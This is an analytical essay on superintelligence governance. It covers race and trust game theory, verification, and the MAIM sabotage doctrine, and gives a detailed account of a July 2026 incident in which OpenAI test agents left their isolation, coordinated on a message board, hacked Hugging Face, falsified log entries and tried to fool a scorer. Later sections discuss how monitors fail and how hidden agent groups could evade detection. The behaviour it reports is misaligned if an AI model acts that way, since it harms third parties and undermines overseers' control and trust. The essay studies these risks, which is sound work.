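Whether states could keep such an agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose two governments must each choose to race or to restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives illustrative values of each result for the government making the choice, with higher numbers being better.

| Its own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
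|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the probability that the other government restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average, or 1 + 3*q*. Racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *q* is one half or more. In this situation, which game theorists call a trust dilemma, both governments would like the agreement to hold, but each will race if it thinks the other probably will.

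Now suppose that a government that races alone gets 5, because it expects to keep control of the machine and rule unopposed. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*q*, which is always 1 more than restraint. Both governments race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust solves it, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

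Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma because the dangers of racing make even racing alone worse than mutual restraint. In their model, mutual restraint is worth 10 and a mutual race is worth 1. Their table gives 2 to a state that restrains itself alone and 0 to a state that races alone, which appears to be the wrong way round. With those numbers, restraint would always be best and neither state would need to trust the other, which contradicts their text. If the two values are swapped, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 1 + *q*, where *q* is the probability that the other state restrains itself. A government should then restrain itself if it thinks that probability is at least one in nine.

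That is much less trust than the one half in the first example, and the difference comes entirely from the numbers. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But in another of their examples, restraint requires much more trust. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so they take the smaller risk and build it. If building it ruled out the Chinese danger, as the example implies, they would hold back only once they were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint.

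The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy. If these raised the total risk of disaster from racing to 50%, American leaders would need to be only a little over 50% sure that China would hold back. The case for a trust dilemma thus depends on how dangerous each government believes a race to be. A government cannot see its rival's beliefs directly, so it may not know whether the rival is frightened of a race or tempted by it.

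### Detection in time

Katzke and Futerman see verification mainly as a source of trust, but it can also deter a government that is tempted to cheat. Suppose again that racing alone is worth 5. The other side notices with probability *d*, early enough to start racing too, and both then get 2. Cheating on a state that would otherwise restrain itself is therefore worth 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 3*d*. Restraint is worth 4, so it is at least as good as cheating if *d* is at least one third, even if inspectors miss two cheaters in three.

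This assumes that the government is sure its rival will show restraint. If it isn't, detection also protects it against the rival's cheating, since a state that notices cheating in time gets 2 instead of 1. If the payoff from racing alone is 3, a government should restrain itself when *q*, the probability that its rival does the same, is at least (1 − *d*)/2. If that payoff is 5, the threshold is (1 − *d*)/(2*d*).

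| Chance of detection in time | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 3 | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no confidence is enough |
| one third | 33% | 100% |
| one half | 25% | 50% |
| four fifths | 10% | 12.5% |

Better detection reduces the trust that governments need in both cases, and in the prisoner's dilemma it makes possible an agreement that otherwise could not last. But the timing of detection matters a great deal. If a caught cheater kept part of its head start and got 3 instead of 2, *d* would have to be at least one half. If it got more than 4, even certain detection would not deter it.

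Katzke and Futerman think detection is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites could see during construction. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices on the chips could add further evidence. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms needed much less computing power. The sudden leap they assume would add to the difficulty, since inspectors who noticed only the leap might have no time left to respond.

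A visible data centre also has many possible uses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian forms are often identical and inspectors would have to pry into both. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think superintelligence projects would stand out. Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes, or whether its use is authorised, but he thinks checks on hardware and software together might. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. That might help count military systems, but a civilian laboratory could still build a superintelligence.

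### MAIM and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same fear of a rival's superintelligence and propose to use that fear for deterrence. They call their system of mutual threats of sabotage MAIM. They believe something like it already exists, because governments can attack each other's data centres, and they want to make it more orderly.

The attacks would form an escalation ladder. A government might first corrupt a training run in secret, then openly attack data centres with software, then strike them or their power supply with physical weapons. In the last steps, it would threaten assets unrelated to AI. After each step, the target could back down before a worse attack followed. To keep the ladder usable, states would agree on which projects are acceptable, build data centres away from cities and avoid fortifying them heavily.

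Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are currently easy to disrupt. The data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, the companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which work by interrupting a project before it succeeds. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, threatens retaliation after an attack.

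In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution behind nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can remove a threat even if the victim never learns who did it, which is a fair reply only if the sabotage works.

### Red lines and lost months

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay in which David Abecassis speaks only for himself, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Among other things, the forbidden action must require crossing a red line first, rivals must be able to monitor that line, and the threatened loss must outweigh the possible gain. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this is too late because the next step might follow too quickly for anyone to respond.

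Earlier red lines also have problems. A company that builds a better programming assistant also gets a model that is better at AI research, and giving a finished model new tools may make it more capable. Developers themselves have trouble predicting these abilities, and a foreign spy would have more trouble. A state could also advance in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

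Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give fully automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be exact, though they accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as one. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison is limited because a country knows when its power grid has failed, while a rival's automated research might produce no such obvious sign.

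It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. According to MIRI, developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis had taken part in war games in which both sides sabotaged each other and kept going, only more slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, is similarly unsure in his review *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* whether sabotage would cause a delay of even a few months, or how much such a delay would matter. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over the work and check it for errors.

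An attack that only delays a project may not deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, add that a state would lose about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might continue and risk the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful. They could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research. If the rival also refused all talks, its intentions would be clear. This is a reasonable case that sabotage could slow a race, which is a weaker claim than that MAIM would prevent one.

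### Escalation and resilience

A state could make up for weak sabotage by threatening broader punishment, but this would bring it closer to war. Mazarr argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each government would watch the other for a moment nobody can define, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expected an attack might also hurry to finish first.

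Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this describes any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make war less likely. They are right that governments could attack AI projects without such a doctrine. But Mazarr thinks the United States and China could instead formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could dominate.

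Such a promise has its own commitment problem, because a government that feared for its survival might break it. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough and relies most on resilience, with states dispersing, concealing and protecting their data centres and remaining able to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry better able to withstand attack, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

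Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to remain exposed. It may also conflict with inspection, because hiding a data centre from missiles also hides it from worried rival governments, which may imagine something worse than what is there. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes, but China's own resilience would make that harder. Fortified sites would avoid some of this problem if governments were willing to let inspectors in.

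### Knowing what the other side is doing

Under MAIM, a state that detects cheating responds with an attack instead of racing. If a cheater who was caught got 1 instead of 2, cheating would be worth 5 − 4*d*, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from one third to one quarter. Harsher punishment would lower that chance further. But when *d* is zero, cheating is still worth 5 however harsh the punishment, because nobody knows about the cheating.

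Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other believes. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, a government must expect its rivals to recognise a bid for superintelligence, act against it, and either stop it or start a total war. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz adds that the rewards for secrecy would be immense, and that a government might miss the danger or prefer to ignore it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to AI as American ones.

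Spying may still produce too many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service recognises 90% of the real bids but also mistakes 10% of the harmless projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise the alarm about 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 68% of the time. If inspections meant that only 1% of harmless projects were misjudged, it would be wrong about 17% of the time. An honest state might therefore welcome inspectors even if it had no faith in treaties, because they would make it less likely to be attacked by mistake.

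Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want inspections, and suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack whoever crosses a line if it needs the inspections to know when someone has crossed it. Abecassis would therefore monitor something easier to see, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, and forbid the most advanced development much earlier, which would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with espionage and grow into international verification, because states won't rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason. This answers MIRI's objection only if the early espionage is good enough to prevent a mistaken attack.

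Agreements may also need to be backed by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has called for states to destroy an unlawful data centre by airstrike if necessary. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the race itself might be enough to enforce an agreement, but this would require considerable restraint from governments that they elsewhere expect to attack each other. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would use trade measures first, including cutting off a violator's supply of chips, and keep military action for extreme cases. He distinguishes a strike against a state that has broken an agreed rule from a strike based only on the attacker's fears. In the first case, the accused state would have known the rule beforehand and could have let inspectors show that it was complying.

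## Permanent loss of control and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Governments can threaten or bargain with a rival state, but they might be unable to do either with an AI system that had escaped human control. Even a well-meaning company could build such a system by mistake. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. (An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using software tools.) OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The loss of control was not permanent, because both companies regained control of their systems, but the incident provides evidence about an argument that has long rested mostly on reasoning.

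### The argument in four steps

1. Training does not guarantee that an AI system will pursue the goals its developers intended.
2. Many different goals would give a system reasons to resist shutdown and to gain resources.
3. A system much more capable than the people overseeing it could succeed in both.
4. If it succeeded, people could not reverse the result.

The first step follows from how developers train AI models. They give a model many tasks, reward results that a grader approves of, and adjust the model based on those rewards, rather than writing its goals into it directly. But a grader can reward only what it measures. Similarly, a teacher who marks only final answers can't tell from them whether a student has learned mathematics or learned to copy. When a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, researchers call it reward hacking.

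OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the attack. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the perfect result. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the computer and changed the time that way. In one training run for the model mainly responsible for the attack, this kind of behaviour became more common as training went on. There is thus good evidence that training can produce bad habits, but much less that it produces long-term goals, and a habit of cheating at tests is very different from a plan to escape human control.

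The second step follows mostly from logic. If an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task while it keeps running and no chance once someone switches it off, it has a reason to stay on. This holds whatever the task is, even if the agent places no value on its own existence. Money, computing power and access to other systems are likewise useful for many tasks. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. A system that cared enough about obeying its operators would still accept shutdown, so the second step is dangerous mainly when training has already gone wrong.

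For the third step, proponents often compare people to an amateur playing chess against a champion. The amateur cannot say which move will beat him, but he can be fairly sure that he will lose. An important difference is that chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people start with all the factories, power stations and armies. The fourth step assumes that the system would use its success to prevent correction, perhaps by spreading copies of itself or by making people too dependent on it to switch it off. Nobody has observed either step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that present evidence is about particular abilities that might contribute to a loss of control, and does not show that current systems could cause a full one.

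### Degrees of loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" can describe events as minor as a car skidding or as severe as human extinction. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions for AI. In a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the term covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not say that the loss must be permanent.

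The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, defines loss of control more strictly than the senators do. Its 2025 definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to ASIS International, the 2026 edition's definition covers cases where regaining control is either expensive or impossible. The July incident would count as loss of control under the senators' definition but not under the report's 2025 definition, because the two companies had a clear path to regaining control and followed it.

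Stix and her co-authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their report, explains that they reviewed 130 works and found 12 concrete scenarios. They rated each scenario for severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. They ended up with three degrees:

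- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The July incident looks like a deviation, because the companies contained it within weeks and no published account suggests losses on a national scale. It would have been closer to a bounded loss of control if, for example, the agents had disabled a country's payment system and engineers had needed months to rebuild it.

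Permanent loss of control is a wider category than Apollo's strict loss of control because it includes outcomes that people might survive. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their report because it is so uncertain, but a state deciding whether to support international checks has reason to care about it.

### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

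Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, but some of the flaws did not make this possible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had also given some agents much more time to reason than its customers' agents get. The longer these agents worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task.

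On 8 July some of the agents set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that some agents acted as coordinators and handed out jobs, while others recruited volunteers for risky experiments. The agents developed rules for vetoing each other's plans, and they began to sign their messages after one accidentally impersonated another.

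The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, began in earnest on 11 July. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

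The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to strange activity inside its own systems, where agents had gained administrator access. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then stopped the test and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used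 the research model's family, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over part of its systems. It shut them out and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

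### What the agents were trying to do

The models wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read what had led them to attack. Saying that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something is shorthand for what it wrote, whether or not it has a mind.

In July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, and most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's test did not check the record, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

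OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference may partly reflect how motives were labelled. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' work. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the results carefully.

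The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this manipulation. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

About 7% of the records METR examined contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned fooling the scorer, with very little about fooling people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately rely on, but METR found altered entries in the records OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, anyone investigating a future incident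 will have to check whether the agents have tampered with the evidence.

METR's account also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, a period that Fortune (2026) described as narrow in August. OpenAI could also remove non-public information and some technical details that it regarded as intellectual property. The outside researchers could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The inquiry also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish this.

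Other organisations had similar trouble in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own hacking tests, which METR cites as another case of improvised message boards. In September, according to The Next Web, the Institute said that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute ran this test with OpenAI's hacking filters off, and no real organisation was at risk. The same month, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused much of the work on its most capable models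 after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one company or one faulty test, although nearly all of them happened during testing or training.

### From a contained incident to a permanent loss

The incident is strong evidence that current AI agents can work together in large numbers on tasks their developer has not approved, and that the effects can reach other companies. It also supports part of the argument's second step. In METR's sample of 100 agents, the reasoning of 66 showed a broad interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, beyond finding a particular answer.

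The incident gives little support to the idea that the agents would resist shutdown, and the investigators did not describe a group that fought to stay alive. Several agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted the failure and decided to wait. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that gives up its own run to help a group might also help the group to survive.

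The agents also had no lasting independence. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and most of them stopped when their runs ended. They were not superintelligent either. They misunderstood how the test worked and spent days on an elaborate, unnecessary project. An opponent far more capable than its overseers would presumably have made fewer mistakes.

Recovery was hard even without an opponent trying to prevent it. After OpenAI's clean-up in early July, new agents soon repeated the behaviour because the model had learned it in training. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. To remove unwanted behaviour, a company must find every affected model and everything the agents have left in its systems. OpenAI overlooked one version of the research model for several days.

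A more lasting version of the incident might begin inside an AI company. Agents that wanted to hide from people as well as from a scorer might set up a hidden group of copies on the company's computers and tamper with the systems meant to detect them. If the company was also handing over more and more of its research to AI, the hidden group could influence the next models, which would be better at hiding. By then, governments might depend on the company's products. Each step is possible, but the July incident is evidence only for the beginning. A security team could also stop the agents at any point before they controlled something too important to switch off.

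### Whether it was an ordinary engineering fault

Sceptics can reasonably say that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, turned off its filters, failed to isolate its test properly and ignored its alarms. Engineers know how to fix these problems. OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. In its follow-up tests, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also says its new monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

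These are real improvements, though it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened than for the next one. A hundredfold reduction may also leave many failures when a company runs a huge number of agents. If a company runs 50,000 agents and 5% of them misbehave, the reduction would cut the number of misbehaving agents from 2,500 to 25. Even 25 could matter, since in July a single agent set up the main message board and hundreds of others joined it.

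CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report says that the company saw the incident as equally a failure of security and of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The rare combination of events may become more common, because companies want agents that keep working on hard problems for a long time and cooperate with other agents, and those qualities helped to produce the attack.

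Apollo Research accepts that a disaster might start with an ordinary fault. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, access and authority for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger might be a system pursuing the wrong goal, or a malfunction in one whose goals are fine. Since no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults, Apollo thinks loss of control would eventually follow unless people kept preventing it. Every change to the system or its uses would create another chance of losing control.

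Those odds depend on whether engineers learn faster than the systems become dangerous. If each major change carried a 1% risk of disaster, the total risk would reach 50% after 69 changes. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each change, the total would never exceed 2%. Aviation became much safer because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could correct the next aircraft. The sceptics are right to expect similar learning from incidents like July's, but that learning would not help with the first failure that people could not recover from.

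### Whether AI can help to control AI

People overseeing a very capable system could use other AI systems to read its reasoning, check its work and block dangerous actions. OpenAI already has one model review the actions of another, and says that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the July records it tested. METR also relied on AI for its investigation. It used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, because people could not have done the same work in the time available.

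GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that the model made errors a sensible human researcher would probably have avoided, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch any analyst lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

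Using several AI monitors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, together they miss 1%. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same actions, and together still miss 10%. Developers can reduce this problem by training monitors separately or by using a weaker model that they have more reason to trust, though a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one is doing.

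In 1965, Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. In the more careful modern version, people would use each generation of AI to check a slightly more capable one, so they would not have to trust a superintelligence from the start. This might work if the steps are small and the checks are good enough to keep errors from building up across generations. Nobody has shown whether it would work all the way to superintelligence.

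### Whether intelligence is enough for power

Even a superintelligent AI system would need electricity, chips, repairs and some way to act in the physical world, and people control all of these. Fearon's point about armies, that turning a clever design into military power still takes many factories and human decisions, also applies to an AI system trying to gain power. This dependence on people is probably the best reason to doubt that an AI system could suddenly seize control of the world soon after becoming superintelligent.

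Apollo describes one path to loss of control in which companies and governments deliberately hand over much of the power. They put capable systems in charge of important work and give them wide access, perhaps because the benefits are immediate and the risk seems small. In another path, the systems extend their own access beyond what people intended, as the July agents did on a small scale when they took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The two paths can combine, since a system that already has wide legitimate access needs to gain less without permission.

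*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that loss of control could also come about gradually, as AI systems acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence. This could happen without any conflict. A government that had replaced most of its officials with AI might find, years later, that it no longer had anyone who could do the work or understand the decisions. It could still order the systems to stop, but it might then be unable to collect taxes. It is doubtful that this would be irreversible, because people can relearn skills if they have enough time and nothing prevents them. Permanent loss of control is more likely if the systems can also resist.

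The need for physical power makes a slow loss of control more plausible than a sudden one. A slow loss would give people more chances to notice and intervene, although each intervention would mean giving up something useful. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could not yet cause loss-of-control scenarios and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might.

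### Why one country's failure would affect the others

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and it bore much of the damage when the test went wrong. A foreign country could be in the same position. If a system copied itself to machines in several countries, the government of the country where it was built could not shut it down alone. The other governments would need to find the copies in their countries and agree to act at about the same time, since any copy they missed could spread again.

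A country's own safety rules would give it little protection against a permanent loss of control, because a developer in any country could cause one. If ten countries each had one advanced AI developer, and each developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%. If one country made its own developer perfectly safe, the risk to its people would fall only to about 17%. If all ten countries halved their developers' risk, it would fall to about 10%. Each country would therefore gain more from all ten halving the risk than from eliminating its own developer's risk, but only if the others actually did their part.

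An international incident might also be mistaken for an attack by a state. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI discovered the connection only after its own alarms went off and the two companies compared their findings. Those companies had good reason to cooperate, but if a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American defence contractor, or an American company's agents into a Chinese one, the victim's government might have spent the intervening days preparing to retaliate. Even if the developer truthfully denied ordering the attack, that government would have little reason to believe it.

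Inspectors trying to prevent such a failure would need to see more than the data centres that satellites can photograph. The useful evidence in July was in records of the models' reasoning, alarm logs and training histories, all of which belonged to OpenAI. The company invited METR, a trusted outsider in the same country, to see some of it, but METR still had to leave out details that OpenAI considered commercially sensitive. Foreign inspectors would be asking a laboratory to show much the same material to its country's chief rival.

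## How likely the dangers are: the assessments and forecasts of 2026

People often state the danger of superintelligence as a single percentage, which usually combines the answers to four questions: whether anyone will build superintelligence, when, whether it would permanently escape human control, and whether it would give one state a decisive military advantage. Two people who differ modestly on each question can therefore give very different percentages.

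### Four questions inside one number

Suppose Anna and Ben estimate the danger of permanent loss of control by answering a series of questions, each of which assumes that the answer to the previous one was yes. The figures are invented.

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone build superintelligence by 2050? | 40% | 80% |
| Will it escape its developers' control? | 20% | 40% |
| Will people be unable ever to regain control? | 25% | 50% |
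| All three | 2% | 16% |

Ben's total is eight times Anna's, although each of his answers is only twice hers. For the military danger, the last two questions would be whether one state gets a long lead and whether that lead defeats its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If Anna answers 20% and 10%, and Ben 40% and 20%, their totals for this danger are 0.8% and 6.4%. The two dangers could occur together, so Anna's chance of at least one of them is between 2% and 2.8%, and Ben's is between 16% and 22.4%.

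This method can also mislead. Anyone who divides a scenario into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance will get 11% for the whole scenario, and may forget that the same disaster could happen in other ways.

The date when superintelligence arrives matters because engineers may get better at controlling AI with more time. Suppose two people disagree only about the date. Both think that superintelligence is certain to come eventually, and that the chance of losing control is 40% if it comes early and 10% if it comes late. If one of them thinks early and late are equally likely, she puts the overall chance of losing control at 25%. If the other thinks there is only a 10% chance that it comes early, he puts the overall chance at 13%.

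### The two scientific assessments

Two international groups of scientists reviewed the evidence in 2026, and neither gave a numerical estimate of the danger. The International AI Safety Report was published in February, with advice from more than 100 experts. In it, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave them the opportunity.

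The evidence on ability was mixed. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they might have to rent it to copy themselves elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also judged that agents could not yet work alone for long, because they lost track of their progress and handled surprises badly. That judgement was soon out of date, since OpenAI's agents kept up an unauthorised project for days in July.

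On tendency, they thought it was unclear whether today's misbehaviour is a sign of worse to come. Opportunity depends on what people let the systems do. An AI system that can rent servers and move money has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

The experts disagreed about whether human extinction was a plausible result. Those who thought it implausible believed either that AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues took neither side. They described the risk as uncertain in likelihood and potentially extreme in severity, and listed what was missing, including detailed accounts of how a disaster would unfold and agreed thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous.

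The second assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July, a week before the agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their message board. The UN General Assembly created the panel, whose 40 scientists and other experts serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for the UN. The report warns that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that the risk of losing control grows significantly as systems get more freedom to act. The panel also considers present oversight poor at dealing with models that hide their abilities or recognise when someone is testing them.

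Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chaired the UN panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. UN News' *'The science is here'* also listed the lack of guarantees first among the panel's warnings. This is a good reason for more research but a poor basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe, because a guarantee would be missing whether the chance were one in two or one in a million.

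At the launch, the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She told the United Nations briefing that 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on the text, so the most contested claims needed the most evidence. The panel is therefore unlikely to have simply adopted its most alarmed members' views. But the same process would have removed the most reassuring claims too, so the text may be closer to the middle of the panel's opinion than to the minimum of its concern.

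The two assessments are also not independent of each other. Bengio and the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir worked on both, and the United Nations panel cites the February report for several of its conclusions. One is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. Bengio and colleagues put more stress on the opposite mistake of acting too early and getting stuck with measures that do not work.

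Experts who see the same evidence can still disagree about as much as they did before. Suppose laboratory models would have a 90% chance of lying and evading shutdown in a world heading for disaster, and a 60% chance in a world where engineers later fixed the problem. After seeing such behaviour, a person who began with a 10% estimate of disaster should raise it to about 14%, and a person who began with 50% should raise it to 60%.

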